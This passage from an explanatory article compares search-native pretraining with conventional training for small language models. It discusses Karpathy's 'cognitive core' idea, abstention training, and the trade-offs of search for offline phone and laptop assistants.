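Ponkshe and colleagues compared models trained this way with conventional ones that used the same amount of computation. Both kinds then received the same search-heavy fine-tuning. The scores are averages over eight sets of questions, with web search:

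| Parameters | Search taught only afterwards | Search from the start | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 22.4% | 26.2% | 3.8 |
| 1.4 billion | 33.1% | 36.0% | 2.9 |
| 3.3 billion | 36.9% | 39.4% | 2.5 |

With a more typical fine-tuning mixture, which contained less search, the search-trained models' advantage was 5.7 to 7.4 points. Part of this came from their better queries. When a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the queries, the conventional models improved more than the search-trained ones, and at 3.3 billion parameters the conventional model scored higher. In another comparison at that size, with one web search per question and a different scoring method, the two models scored 36.8% and 36.9%. Search training may therefore be most useful for the smallest models.

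After search-heavy fine-tuning, the 3.3-billion-parameter model did worse than the conventional model when search was off, answering 5.0% of questions compared with 15.4%. The search-trained models were also more likely to repeat a false fact that the researchers had put into a page.

The experiment did not test the important skill of deciding whether a search is needed, because the program forced one at the start of every answer. Pretraining the largest model also took only about 1% as much computation as pretraining SmolLM3-3B, a released model of similar size, so the advantage might not persist with full-scale training.

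### The case for keeping facts outside

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, has argued for going much further and building a "cognitive core", a model of a few billion parameters that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability", as quoted in the LessWrong post *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*. Such a model would keep skills in its weights and look facts up. If it looked facts up reliably, a founding year missing from its weights would no longer be a fault.

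The idea also makes efficient use of computation. Goedecke points out in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* that a phone picking out an important email gains little from running its calculations through weights that store the kings of England. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) formalises the argument. The chance of guessing unknown information correctly falls exponentially with the number of bits it contains, whereas one search can return all of it. A guess at one founding year is right about once in 512 attempts, and guesses at ten unrelated years are all right about once in 10²⁷.

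Some researchers have built models on this principle. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) moves facts from the training text into a database and does not train the model to predict them. In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) developed a more flexible way to look up facts. With its knowledge base, their 360-million-parameter model did about as well as GPT-4o mini on SimpleQA Verified and better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The larger models presumably answered from memory, as is usual on that test, so the comparison shows how well a tiny model can answer with a good knowledge base rather than how much it knows.

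### What a model with search still needs to know

Goedecke doubts that reasoning can be separated from facts. People learn to reason from concrete examples, and a model without those examples might lose the skill. Results from Ponkshe and colleagues suggest that some separation is possible. Their 3.3-billion-parameter model was 10 points worse than the conventional one at closed-book questions, but only 0.7 points worse on eight tests of language and common sense. But those tests require everyday knowledge, which the model had learned from its training text. The experiment supports leaving out rare facts but not background knowledge, which a model also needs to write a good query.

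Karpathy's proposal also needs a model that recognises what it does not know. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy described a billion-parameter model that might be possible in 20 years, saying "it knows that it doesn't know". The blog Solenya quotes this remark and says the prediction has already come true. Support from current models is mixed, because some usually search when they lack an answer and others usually do not. Abstention training can make models with 7 or 8 billion parameters better at recognising their limits, though they still make many mistakes.

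A program can avoid this problem by searching every time, but that can introduce errors. According to *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025), outside evidence can correct a weakly held wrong answer but can also replace a strongly held right one. If a model gets 98% of capitals right from memory and 94% after reading search results, searching on every question about capitals adds four errors per hundred. If the same model gets 2% of founding years right from memory and 90% with search, searching prevents 88 errors per hundred. Searching every time is better than never searching, but a model that could judge its own knowledge would do better still, because it could search only when its memory was unreliable.

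Long answers are harder to correct because a search may cover only some of the claims. Suppose a biography contains 20 claims. The search results cover 15, which the model gets right 98% of the time, and it fills in the other five from memory with 60% accuracy. On average, the biography will contain 2.3 false claims, 2 of them from the five the search did not cover. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) addresses this by checking the whole answer against retrieved sources during training. An answer with even one unsupported claim loses the entire reward, which encourages the model to leave out claims it cannot support.

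Lin and colleagues argue for keeping more facts in the weights. Retrieval needs extra storage, makes prompts longer and delays the answer. They also think a model may be better at connecting facts it has learned than facts scattered across separate documents. So far this is mostly a hope, since they acknowledge that a substantial gap remains between closed-book models and models with retrieval, and their tests on FinanceBench show it.

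### An assistant on an offline phone

Without a connection, a phone assistant cannot search the web, so its closed-book error rate applies to every question. Abstention training matters most in this case. On Natural Questions, KARL cut Llama's wrong answers from 553 to 167 per 1,000. On a different test, undoing 4-bit rounding in Qwen2.5-7B would have prevented about 25 wrong answers per 1,000. The two figures are not directly comparable, but the choice of test probably does not explain such a large difference. It is less clear whether abstention training works as well on obscure facts in the smaller models that fit on most phones, or whether its effect survives quantisation.

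A user who cannot train a model can compare hallucination rates, choose the largest suitable model that fits at 4 bits, and tell it not to answer when unsure. Precision matters more below 4 bits, especially for models with about a billion parameters. A model trained to rely on search would be a poor choice for a phone with nothing to search.

An offline phone can still carry documents. In one of Ponkshe and colleagues' comparisons, a searchable copy of Wikipedia raised the conventional 3.3-billion-parameter model's score from 15.4% to 28.4%, and the search-trained model's from 5.0% to 27.5%. Their version of English Wikipedia contains about 4 billion tokens, or 16 GB of uncompressed text at roughly four characters per token. This takes up storage, and phones usually have much more storage than memory. For a narrow purpose, such as a repair guide, a developer could also use Active Reading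 to train the guide's contents into the model's weights.

### A laptop assistant with search always on

Searching on every question prevents a laptop assistant's model from skipping a search it needs, but the model can still misread a page or guess when the results lack the answer, so abstention training remains useful. In tests by Wei and colleagues, this training prevented most of Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers, and supplying documents as well mainly increased the number of right ones. Search alone can help far more when the model is stronger and the questions are simpler, as it did for GPT-5.6 Luna on facts that had changed.

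The search software can also make a large difference without any training. For example, Gemma 4 31B stopped accepting false claims about athletes' clubs once the right page was in its prompt. After that, the best use of spare memory is probably a larger model at 4 bits, with enough left for an 8-bit key-value cache so that the model can read long pages accurately. Search-Native Pretraining would add a few points for most of the model sizes tested, but only a developer training a new model can use it.

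Even this assistant will sometimes lose its connection or get no useful results. The program should then tell the user that the search failed, because an answer from memory can look just like one based on search results.
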